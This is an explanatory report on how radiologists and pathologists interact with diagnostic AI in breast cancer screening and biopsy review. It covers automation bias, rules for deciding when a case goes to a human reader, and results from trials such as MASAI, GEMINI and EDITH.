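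A better test keeps the advice the same and changes only its label. Gaube and colleagues did this in 2021, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Humans wrote all the advice, but some of it carried an AI label. Wrong advice made people less accurate whichever label it had. However, Madhavan and Wiegmann found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate.

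### An experiment with hidden and disclosed sources

A team at Strasbourg University Hospital studied this question in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women who had 95 cancers between them. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each did a first reading and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read every case with one first reader's marks on the screen and made the final decision to keep, delete or add marks.

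For each second reader, a random half of the cases came with the AI's marks and the rest with a human's. A separate random draw determined whether the second reader was told the source. All marks appeared as identical boxes, so their style did not reveal it.

The published percentages imply the following counts, with each breast scored separately:

| | Human read first | AI read first |
|---|---|---|
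| Cancers found | 156 of 172 (90.7%) | 167 of 196 (85.2%) |
| Cancer-free breasts passed as normal | 592 of 708 (83.6%) | 544 of 684 (79.5%) |
| All correct decisions | 748 of 880 (85.0%) | 711 of 880 (80.8%) |

The researchers estimated two effects. One, the total effect, is the change in final accuracy when an AI replaces the human first reader, which reflects both the AI's accuracy and how second readers respond to it. The odds of a correct final decision were a quarter lower when the AI read first (odds ratio 0.75).

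The controlled direct effect compares second readers' responses to first reads that were equally right or equally wrong. By this measure, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first (the odds ratio is 2.05 in the abstract and 2.14 in the results table). Most of this advantage came from second readers deleting the AI's false alarms.

Second readers can be more likely to correct the AI's errors than a human's and still leave more errors in the final result, because the AI made more to begin with. On its own it had a specificity of 71.5 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the human first readers. In an invented example, a human is wrong about 15 cases in 100 and the second reader corrects 40 percent of those errors, leaving 9. If the AI is wrong about 28 cases and the second reader corrects 57 percent of those errors, the odds of correction are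 twice as high, but 12 errors remain.

Second readers also deleted 13 correct AI marks but no correct human ones. These deletions explain the whole gap in sensitivity between the two procedures. If the readers had kept those 13 marks, the AI-first procedure would have found 180 of 196 cancers, or 92 percent, slightly more than the human-first procedure.

In 6 of the 13 cases, the second readers had not been told that the mark came from an AI, so distrust of AI is unlikely to explain all the dismissals. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres, so many were probably hard to recognise.

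The same problem affects the odds ratio of about 2. The controlled direct effect accounts for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was. Second readers corrected the AI's false alarms in 63 percent of cases involving benign macrocalcifications (large, harmless calcium deposits) but only 21 percent of those involving benign masses. Some of the AI's errors may have been easier to spot than a typical human error. The researchers had also described the AI's common mistakes to the readers, who might have used this to guess the source of an unlabelled box.

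Disclosure seemed to make readers more critical. They corrected errors in 13.6 percent of readings when the source was hidden and 19.1 percent when it was disclosed. The reported test statistic fits 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each, so these are shares of all readings, including those with nothing to correct. The abstract attributes the rise to knowing that the first reader was an AI. But the regression estimates a single effect of disclosure for AI and human first readers together, so learning that a colleague had made the marks might have had a similar effect.

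The second readers had no earlier mammograms, and far more of the women had cancer than in ordinary screening. One of the researchers worked for the AI's manufacturer. Random assignment makes comparisons within the experiment fairly trustworthy, but the exact rates probably don't apply to a real programme.

### When readers follow a wrong AI

Other experiments have found strong automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to establish its credibility. It was wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

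Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test on 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 fictional written cases and recommended what to do next. Each case came with either a sensible or a misleading AI estimate of cancer risk, chosen at random for each resident.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
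|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, years 1–3 of training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, years 4–5 of training | 90.7% | 89.3% |

These figures compare accuracy after right advice with accuracy after wrong advice, rather than accuracy with and without AI, so the drops overstate the harm of adding an AI. Part of each drop comes from right advice raising accuracy, and readers would have made some of the same mistakes unaided.

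Doctors who agree with an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without seeing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that when the AI was wrong, 56.9 percent of doctors gave a matching wrong diagnosis if they could see the AI's, compared with 40.4 percent if the AI ran in the background, hidden from them. The AI's influence therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance.

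Two mammography studies did include a reading without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three Swedish radiologists read and discussed mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI's scores and marks on the screen. Sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent, while specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed.

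In the individual readings, the radiologists dropped 168 of their earlier flags and added only 6. They were right to drop 111, but the other 57 were for women with cancer. They rarely dropped a flag when they had rated the signs as clearly suspicious.

The high proportion of cancers in the study partly explains this. Without AI, the radiologists had flagged far more readily than the original readers of the same mammograms, who had a sensitivity of 61 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, so it moved the radiologists back towards normal practice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in how readily people flag from a general tendency to copy the AI's mistakes. Unlike copying mistakes, the shift can be useful if a programme chooses the AI's threshold well.

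Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose cases that an AI had got wrong. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. With AI, they missed more of the 14 cancers that it had missed, and their median sensitivity on those cases fell from 71 to 39 percent. But they raised fewer false alarms on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, where their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent.

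A low score next to a mark may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three AI marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged her without AI, but only two did with it. The readers may also have flagged less because it was their second reading. In both this study and the Swedish one, readers worked first without AI and then with it, and neither study had a comparison group that read twice without AI.

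Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" because readers searched the images less thoroughly, but a reduction this small seems unlikely to explain most of a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at the cancers and judged them harmless.

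Radiologists can perform better on average with an AI that is usually right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half showing cancer, and were better at telling cancers from healthy cases when they had AI support. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that the 12 radiologists looked longer at the lesions, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Taib and colleagues' result is much worse because they selected the AI's mistakes, so it indicates how those mistakes affect radiologists but not how often they occur.

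### How much bias a screening programme could absorb

Researchers in Victoria, Australia, used 149,105 past screening episodes to estimate how automation bias would affect a whole screening programme. In their simulation, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its verdict in a chosen share of cases. They modelled switching only when the AI was right, only when it was wrong, and regardless of who was right.

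When the AI replaced one of two readers, only the arbiter could see its verdict. With unbiased arbiters, this design found 82.3 percent of cancers, compared with 79.8 percent for the existing programme. Sensitivity fell below the existing level only when arbiters deferred to the AI in more than roughly 30 percent of disputes, regardless of whether it was right.

With a single human reader, automation bias improved results. The AI was better than the average reader, so copying it more often made people more accurate. Automation bias could change results most when the AI sorted cases and all the readers saw its output. Sensitivity rose by 5.3 percentage points if readers accepted half of the AI's corrections, and fell by 5.6 points if they accepted half of its errors.

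The 30 percent margin is probably too generous. The simulated arbiters recognised 97.5 percent of the cancers that reached them, a rate taken from disputes between humans. If real arbiters dismiss most of the extra cancers an AI can find, as the London ones did, the programme loses much of the advantage that protects it from automation bias.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies looked at different kinds of AI verdict. An arbiter reviewing a case that only the AI flagged has a marked area to inspect and can usually find a reason to dismiss the flag. If the AI has marked nothing, a reader has to find any cancer unaided and then overrule the AI. Experienced readers seem to be better at rejecting false alarms than at noticing what the AI has missed.

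Clinical use of AI outside breast screening shows a similar imbalance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97 percent of cases when it found no clot and in 84 percent when it found one. This is only weak evidence of bias, because clots are uncommon enough that most negative verdicts are probably right.

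Experience protects readers against an AI's false alarms more than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, and in some cases the AI had raised a false alarm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these cases as unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only 23 percent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable either way. But the NHS readers in Taib and colleagues' study were also experienced, and they still missed many more cancers when the AI gave no warning.

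People learn to ignore an AI that often raises false alarms, and in screening, nearly all flags raised only by the AI are false alarms. The supposed AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, began with ten correct answers in a row. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI to detect bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5 percent found its rate of false alarms acceptable. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 3 percent trusted it when it disagreed.

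Committing to a verdict before seeing the AI's should also reduce automation bias, and Pesapane recommends it to trainees, but it doesn't eliminate the bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 7 percent of consultations, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice, though overall accuracy still improved. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more damaging.

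No experiment has yet isolated how mammogram readers are affected by seeing the AI's advice before, rather than after, making their own judgment. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that researchers are comparing AI information shown immediately with information shown only on request. They are also trying to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that readers see its advice only when it is likely to help.

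People's reliance on an AI also changes as they use it. In a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12 percent by the second. The rate of agreement alone cannot show whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it so carefully.

Feedback on outcomes could help readers judge the AI's flags, but in screening it arrives slowly. The Strasbourg readers received none during the experiment. Pesapane advises radiologists to note every disagreement with the AI and expects them to learn from a year of notes where the tool fails. In breast screening, after a year they would mainly know which of the cases recalled by arbiters were false alarms. Many of the cancers that arbiters dismissed would not be found until the next screen.

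## Rules that decide which disagreements reach a human

A screening programme chooses the rule that combines separate verdicts into a decision, so it has much more control over which disagreements people see than over whether its readers trust an AI too much or too little. It can recall a woman if either reader flags her, or only if both do. It can have people arbitrate, let the AI settle disagreements between people, or let the AI decide alone when its confidence is high enough.

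### What the simpler rules cost

Adding up the Stockholm trial's categories of flags lets us compare several rules on the same 54,991 women. The rows with one radiologist show the average for the two radiologists.

| Rule | Recalls per 1,000 | Known cancers found per 1,000 | Cases people discuss per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and AI, recall on any flag | 83 | 4.2 | 0 |
| One radiologist and AI, recall only on agreement | 15 | 3.0 | 0 |
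| One radiologist and AI, arbitration of every flag | 22 | 4.2 | 83 |
| Two radiologists, arbitration of every flag | 23 | 3.9 | 66 |
| Two radiologists, AI settles their disputes | 25 | 3.8 | 20 |

A cancer is "known" here only if the trial's arbiters recalled the woman and tests confirmed it, so the first and third rows must show the same number of cancers. In reality, recalling every flagged woman would also find some of the cancers that the arbiters dismissed, but it would recall almost four times as many women. Similarly, in the GEMINI study by de Vries and colleagues in Aberdeen, recalling all 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged, instead of the 55 whom the panel chose, would have raised the recall rate from about 4.5 to about 17 percent.

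Recalling women only on agreement takes the least work, since it needs no discussions and leads to few recalls. But it misses more than a quarter of the known cancers that arbitration finds, and avoids only about six false recalls for each cancer it misses in this way. Human arbitration in the London study had a much better ratio, avoiding at least 33 false recalls for each woman with cancer it failed to recall.

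### Letting the AI settle disputes between people

The last row of the table uses the AI as tie-breaker. The two radiologists disagreed on 2,490 women, and the AI had flagged 632 of them. If the AI had settled these disputes, the programme would have recalled those 632 women and found 61 cancers. The human arbiters recalled 507 and found 70. The AI looks slightly worse on both measures, but the comparison favours the arbiters, who could see the AI's result and decided which women had follow-up tests. They dismissed 388 of the women the AI had flagged, and any cancers in that group are missing from the AI's total.

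A German study tested a more cautious version, in which the AI could only cancel a recall. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021) studied 2,257 women whom a consensus conference in Münster had recalled between 2011 and 2013. They used AI to score the areas that had worried the conference, then estimated what would have happened if the conference had dropped every area for which the AI displayed no score. About 600 women, 30 percent of those who had a false alarm, would have avoided it. The conference would also have dropped 17 of the 295 cancers it had caught, reducing sensitivity from 96.7 to 91.1 percent.

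That is about 35 false alarms avoided for each cancer lost, close to the rate for human arbitration in London. The AI did much better on masses, where it would have spared about 200 women a false alarm and lost about two cancers. Twelve of the 17 lost cancers involved calcifications. A programme could therefore let the AI advise on masses and leave calcifications to people. This would help because human arbiters can be very inconsistent about masses, as the pairs in Guildford were.

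The Münster study covers only women whom the conference had recalled, so it cannot show whether an AI would have caught cancers that the conference dismissed. The study's AI did not mark 72 of the 295 cancers by itself, and it scored 55 of those only after a reader clicked on the spot. The AI's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, took part in the research.

The tie-breaker rule also saves less work than replacing the second reader with AI. An AI cannot fairly settle a dispute in which it is one of the two readers, so the programme has to keep both human readers and saves only the arbitration. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitration was equivalent to about 0.2 ordinary reads per woman, while replacing the second reader with AI saved about 0.7 reads per woman, even after the extra arbitrations.

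### When to hand a case to a human

All these rules treat an AI verdict as a plain yes or no. An AI that estimates the probability of cancer allows a more precise rule, which is to hand a case to a human when the AI's expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus the cost of the human's time:

L_AI(x) > L_H(x) + c

Here x is the mammogram, L_AI(x) and L_H(x) are the average harm to expect if the AI or the human decides, and c is the cost of the human's time. To calculate the losses, let p be the probability that the woman has cancer. As before, H is the harm of a false recall and B the benefit of recalling a woman with cancer. The AI can pass the mammogram or recall the woman, and it should choose whichever has the lower expected loss:

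L_AI(x) = the smaller of p × B and (1 − p) × H

The human's loss depends on their sensitivity s and specificity t for mammograms like this one:

L_H(x) = p × (1 − s) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − t) × H

Suppose a false recall counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer as 40 and the human's time as 0.03. The human procedure finds 75 percent of cancers and correctly clears 97 percent of healthy women, whatever the mammogram looks like.

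| Probability of cancer | Loss if AI passes | Loss if AI recalls | Human's loss plus time | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.07 | AI passes |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.26 | Human decides |
| 30% | 12.00 | 0.70 | 3.05 | AI recalls |

With these numbers, people should read the mammograms that have a 0.2 to 8.6 percent probability of cancer. A human would mostly add false alarms below that range, while the main risk above it is that the human dismisses a cancer.

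The upper limit is much less secure than the lower one, because people miss fewer than a quarter of the cancers that look very suspicious. The London arbiters dismissed about 4 percent of the screen-detected cancers that the AI flagged and upheld 26 percent of its false alarms. If those rates applied to the mammogram with a 30 percent probability, the human's loss, including time, would be 0.69, almost the same as the AI's 0.70. So before a programme lets an AI recall women directly, it needs to know how well people judge cases with that score, because their average accuracy is a poor guide to this.

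The rule also fails if the AI's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the AI puts a woman's probability of cancer at 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent. The expected loss from passing her mammogram as normal is then 0.40, while the expected loss from having a human read it, including the reader's time, is 0.16. A human should read it, but the rule would not assign one.

### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

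*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early German design called decision referral. The AI handles the assessments it makes with high confidence and refers the rest to a radiologist. One part of the system clears mammograms that are very likely normal, and another checks for missed cancers after the radiologist has read the case. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the researchers tested it on nearly 1.2 million old mammograms from eight German screening sites. The combination was more accurate than a single radiologist or the AI alone. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the work and supplied some of the researchers. In the later PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues used the same two ideas in live screening, with "normal" tags and an alert shown to radiologists after a normal verdict.

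Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands took the idea further by letting the AI recall women as well as clear them. They used 41,469 mammography examinations from Utrecht, as described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Their AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision to recall or not stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

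Verboom explains that the separate measure was necessary because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The team compared several measures and chose the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region in the image. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50 percent and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 100 percent. The researchers set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested the thresholds on data from the other half.

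The AI was certain about 38 percent of the examinations. The hybrid procedure would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for double reading. The AI was also better at telling cancers from healthy cases when it was certain (area under the curve 0.96) than when it was not (0.87). For example, the AI would have passed two cancers if it had read alone, but it was uncertain about both, so the hybrid procedure would have sent them to radiologists.

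The AI was certain but wrong about one screen-detected cancer, an in-situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman. In the original screening, the first radiologist passed her mammogram, the second flagged it, and the arbiters recalled her. Under the hybrid rule, no radiologist would have seen the mammogram, so there would have been no disagreement to arbitrate. In an editorial quoted by Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, radiologist Pascal Baltzer wrote that about four in ten cases "did not require a second look". This understates the change, because no radiologist would look at those cases even once.

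Women may object to this. Verboom says that most want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the mammograms of women the AI would recall. This check could catch false alarms such as surgical scars and lumps that have not changed for years. It would add little work, because the AI would make only about 19 percent of recall decisions alone, affecting four or five women per 1,000 screened. Nearly all the saving comes from the roughly 375 women per 1,000 whom the AI clears.

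The benefit of handing over uncertain cases may be smaller than it seems. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The deferral formula accounts for this if s and t describe the human's accuracy on those harder cases, but a programme that used average accuracy would overestimate how well its radiologists read them. The test was also a simulation on mammograms from 2003 to 2018, and a difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 is only about two women in the half the team used for testing.

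Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* summarises a prospective study, published in March 2026, in which radiologists read only about a third of mammograms and the AI excluded the rest as low-risk without a human reader. Cancer detection rose by 15 percent and recalls by nearly 15 percent, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones. A programme that adopted this rule would need far fewer hours of reading but more capacity for further tests.

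### MASAI: two readers for the highest scores

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk score, 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the AI's marks.

About 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This brought the average to about 1.1 reads per woman instead of 2, which accounts for the 44 percent reduction in reading.

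Most mammograms that showed a cancer still had a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, tested the software version used in MASAI on old mammograms and found that 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers scored 10. With a newer version, the figure was 93.5 percent. A software update could therefore halve the share of these cancers that only one person reads, without any change to the rule. Only about 45 percent of interval cancers scored 10 with either version, so the cancers that are hardest to see would usually have had only one reader.

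| | AI-supported group | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, number | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether women in the AI group would have more interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is within the accepted increase, but the interval includes 1 (no difference), so the trial did not show that AI support lowered the rate. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which is true of the women in the trial but could be due to chance.

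The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 38 were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only, and each is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, which gives:

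AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent

Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent

Even with 93 interval cancers too, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 78.4 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity.

MASAI is still the strongest evidence that a screening programme can cut its reading almost in half without harming women, because it compared complete procedures in similar groups on an outcome that matters to patients. But comparing complete procedures cannot show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed.

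Suppose a trial finds 12 more cancers with AI support. The marks may have helped radiologists notice 12 cancers and misled them about none, or they may have revealed 20 while low scores led radiologists to dismiss 8 they would otherwise have caught. The trial's totals would be the same, but the second case would call for a change in how the software presents low scores. The totals also combine the effects of the marks, the scores, the second reader for high-scoring mammograms and the instruction to recall nearly all women in the top 1 percent.

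The individual records do not solve the problem either. A radiologist who has seen the AI's score does not give an independent verdict, and nine in ten mammograms had no second radiologist who could disagree. A programme could separate some of these effects by recording each reader's verdict before showing the AI's result and again afterwards.

Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI this way, according to Lund University. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, is probably too optimistic in calling it "a rather low bar to get started" because a region in principle only has to connect the software to its existing systems. In Britain and Switzerland, AI flag rates changed greatly with the type of mammography machine, and under MASAI's rule such a shift would change which women get a second reader.

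### Seventeen workflows in Aberdeen

A randomised trial can usually test only one or two rules. GEMINI was able to compare 17 on the same 10,889 women because the AI scored every mammogram while two people read it as usual. De Vries and colleagues tested one rule live, in which cases flagged only by the AI got an extra review, and simulated the other 16.

In the simulations, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first. The "triage" rule allowed this whether they agreed to recall the woman or to clear her, while "triage negatives" allowed it only when they agreed to clear her. In all other cases, the second human reader read the mammogram, and any remaining disagreement went to arbitration as usual.

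| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, strictest threshold | 1 fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Triage negatives | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Extra review of AI-only flags (live) | 11 more | +11.3% | +6% |
| Triage negatives plus extra review (main workflow) | 11 more | −0.8% | −31% |

The women no longer recalled under triage negatives were those whom the second reader had flagged but the first reader and the AI had both cleared. The published rates imply that there were about 60 of them, and none had a cancer that screening found. In Stockholm, too, women flagged by only one radiologist were hardly more likely than average to have cancer. A programme can therefore save work and spare women unnecessary tests by no longer looking for this kind of disagreement.

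In the main workflow, a second human no longer checks mammograms that the first reader and the AI have both cleared. Some of the time saved goes to extra review of flags that only the AI has raised. The number of recalls stays almost the same, but more of the recalled women have cancer.

GEMINI can't show which of the better workflows is best. Three of them improved every measure the researchers tested. They found 8.5 to 9.4 percent more cancers, with 2.9 to 5.6 percent fewer recalls and 33 to 36 percent fewer human reads. The main workflow found 10.4 percent more cancers. Routine reading found 106 cancers, so these gains amount to 9, 10 and 11 extra cancers, and the workflows differ by only one or two cancers.

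The study is more useful for showing how many more reviews and recalls a looser threshold requires. The panel examined 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 extra cancers. With a stricter threshold for the extra review, it would have examined 896 cases, recalled 45 women and found 10 of those cancers. The looser threshold therefore required 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls to find one more cancer.

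All the simulated workflows assume that first readers would behave the same way if the second reader were an AI. If first readers flagged more cases, the savings would shrink. Some of the women who would have avoided a recall because they were triaged as negative may also later turn out to have had cancer.

### EDITH: a trial of two rules

Britain's EDITH trial will compare two of these rules with ordinary double reading in live screening. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will use one randomly assigned AI system and run all three procedures, with the procedure for each clinic day chosen at random.

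In the first AI group, the AI replaces the second reader. In the second, the triage group, the AI scores each mammogram first, then one person reads the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones. These readers know what the AI found. Disagreements in both groups go to human arbitration. In the triage group, mammograms with a very high AI score also go to arbitration, even if every human reader has passed them, but the AI cannot recall women by itself.

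The EDITH researchers want to know whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and they will accept no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. A procedure that only just met both targets would find one more cancer for every two extra recalls. Some existing results suggest that meeting both will be difficult. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that recall rates in MASAI's interim analysis were 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without, a difference of about two per 1,000.

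The group in which AI replaces the second reader may have more trouble with the first target. In the London study, after arbitration, the AI procedure recalled only 0.2 more women with cancer per 1,000 than double reading did. If arbiters in EDITH dismiss the AI's flags as often, this group is unlikely to reach one extra cancer per 1,000, however good the AI is. But arbiters who see real patients and gain experience with the AI over months may behave differently. Each centre will start with a short period in which two experts read every mammogram and can also consider the AI's result, partly to become familiar with the AI (University of Warwick participant leaflet, 2026).

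The trial started later than planned. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in February 2025 that testing would start that April, and the registry later listed May 2026. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reported that recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of the 30 sites.

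EDITH will record how often cases go to arbitration and how reader behaviour varies with the AI system, its threshold and the reader's experience. Because the AI in the first group works as a separate reader, researchers should also be able to trace individual disagreements to their outcomes. That will take years, as enrolment continues until November 2028 and three years of follow-up for the last women to join will end in late 2031. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known.

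## How pathologists settle disagreements with AI by testing the tissue again

Arbiters who dismiss a flag on a mammogram may wait years to learn whether they were right. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, seldom wait that long. When they disagree with an AI about a biopsy, the laboratory already has the tissue and can test it again, often within a day.

### What another slice or stain can show

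A laboratory embeds each sample in a block of wax, cuts very thin slices from it and colours them with two standard dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Pathologists recognise cancer mainly by the shape and arrangement of the cells. If these are unclear, the laboratory can cut slices from deeper in the block or use immunohistochemistry, a stain in which antibodies attach to a particular protein and make it visible.

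In the prostate, for example, a layer of basal cells surrounds each benign gland, but cancerous glands nearly always lack this layer. A stain for basal cells therefore helps distinguish the two by colouring the rim of benign glands. In a lymph node, a stain for the protein cytokeratin can reveal a few stray breast cancer cells, because they contain the protein and the node's own cells rarely do.

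Stains can also mislead. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* that some harmless conditions, such as shrunken glands, can lack basal cells in places, and that a cancer occasionally tests positive for basal cells. Pathologists therefore have to read the stain together with the ordinary slide. Sometimes they still can't decide, and report "atypical small acinar proliferation" (ASAP), a small group of glands that looks suspicious but does not prove cancer. A basal-cell stain also can't show how aggressive a prostate cancer is, because pathologists grade the cancer by the pattern of its glands.

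A new slice may also contain different tissue from the one in dispute. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (Perincheri, Levi and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI called Paige Prostate at Yale on 1,876 prostate cores, the thin cylinders of tissue that a biopsy needle removes. The AI did not flag 46 cores in which pathologists had reported cancer or atypical glands. In 19 of these, the abnormal tissue was not on the scanned slice, and in another 16 the scan was unreadable. Only the remaining 11 were real disagreements about the same tissue.

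### Testing every dispute

The best direct evidence on who is right comes from a Brazilian study that tested every disagreement, whether the AI or the pathologists had flagged the sample. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compared Paige Prostate with the joint verdict of two experienced pathologists on 579 samples from 100 patients. The AI and the pathologists disagreed on 42 samples, one because of a data-entry error. The laboratory cut and stained new slices from the other 41.

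The AI alone had flagged 38 of the 41 disputed samples. Eleven of these contained cancer or a lesion that needed follow-up, which the pathologists had missed, and 27 were benign. The pathologists alone had flagged the other three, two of which contained cancer. The pathologists were therefore right in 29 of the disputes.

The laboratory also stained 113 randomly chosen slides on which the AI and the pathologists had agreed, and the stains confirmed every diagnosis. This directly checks for verification bias, as biopsying women whom nobody had flagged would in breast screening. The result is reassuring, but finding no errors in 113 slides is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.6 percent, or about 14 of the 537 samples on which they agreed. The slides also came from only 20 patients, which makes the evidence weaker.

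Overdiagnosis is a concern here too. Nine of the 11 lesions were in the lowest grade group and measured 0.4 millimetres or less, and doctors often monitor such cancers instead of treating them.

### Alerts after the pathologist's verdict

Other laboratories have used AI to catch errors by checking biopsies after a pathologist has reached a diagnosis. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm for breast* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) describes 5,954 breast biopsy cases checked this way at Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel from March 2020 to June 2021. The AI raised an alert for invasive cancer on 272 cases that pathologists had called benign, and on 81 that they had called in-situ cancer or atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer. It also raised alerts for these less serious conditions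 on 237 cases first called benign.

On review, pathologists left the diagnosis unchanged after three-quarters of the alerts, usually because the AI had marked something harmless that resembles cancer, such as dead fat or a benign fibrous growth. For the other quarter, they ordered more slices or stains. Breast screening arbiters follow up far fewer of the AI's flags, about 5 percent in Stockholm, but following one up means recalling a woman who is probably healthy. Another stain costs money and briefly delays the diagnosis, so a pathologist can order one on a much weaker suspicion.

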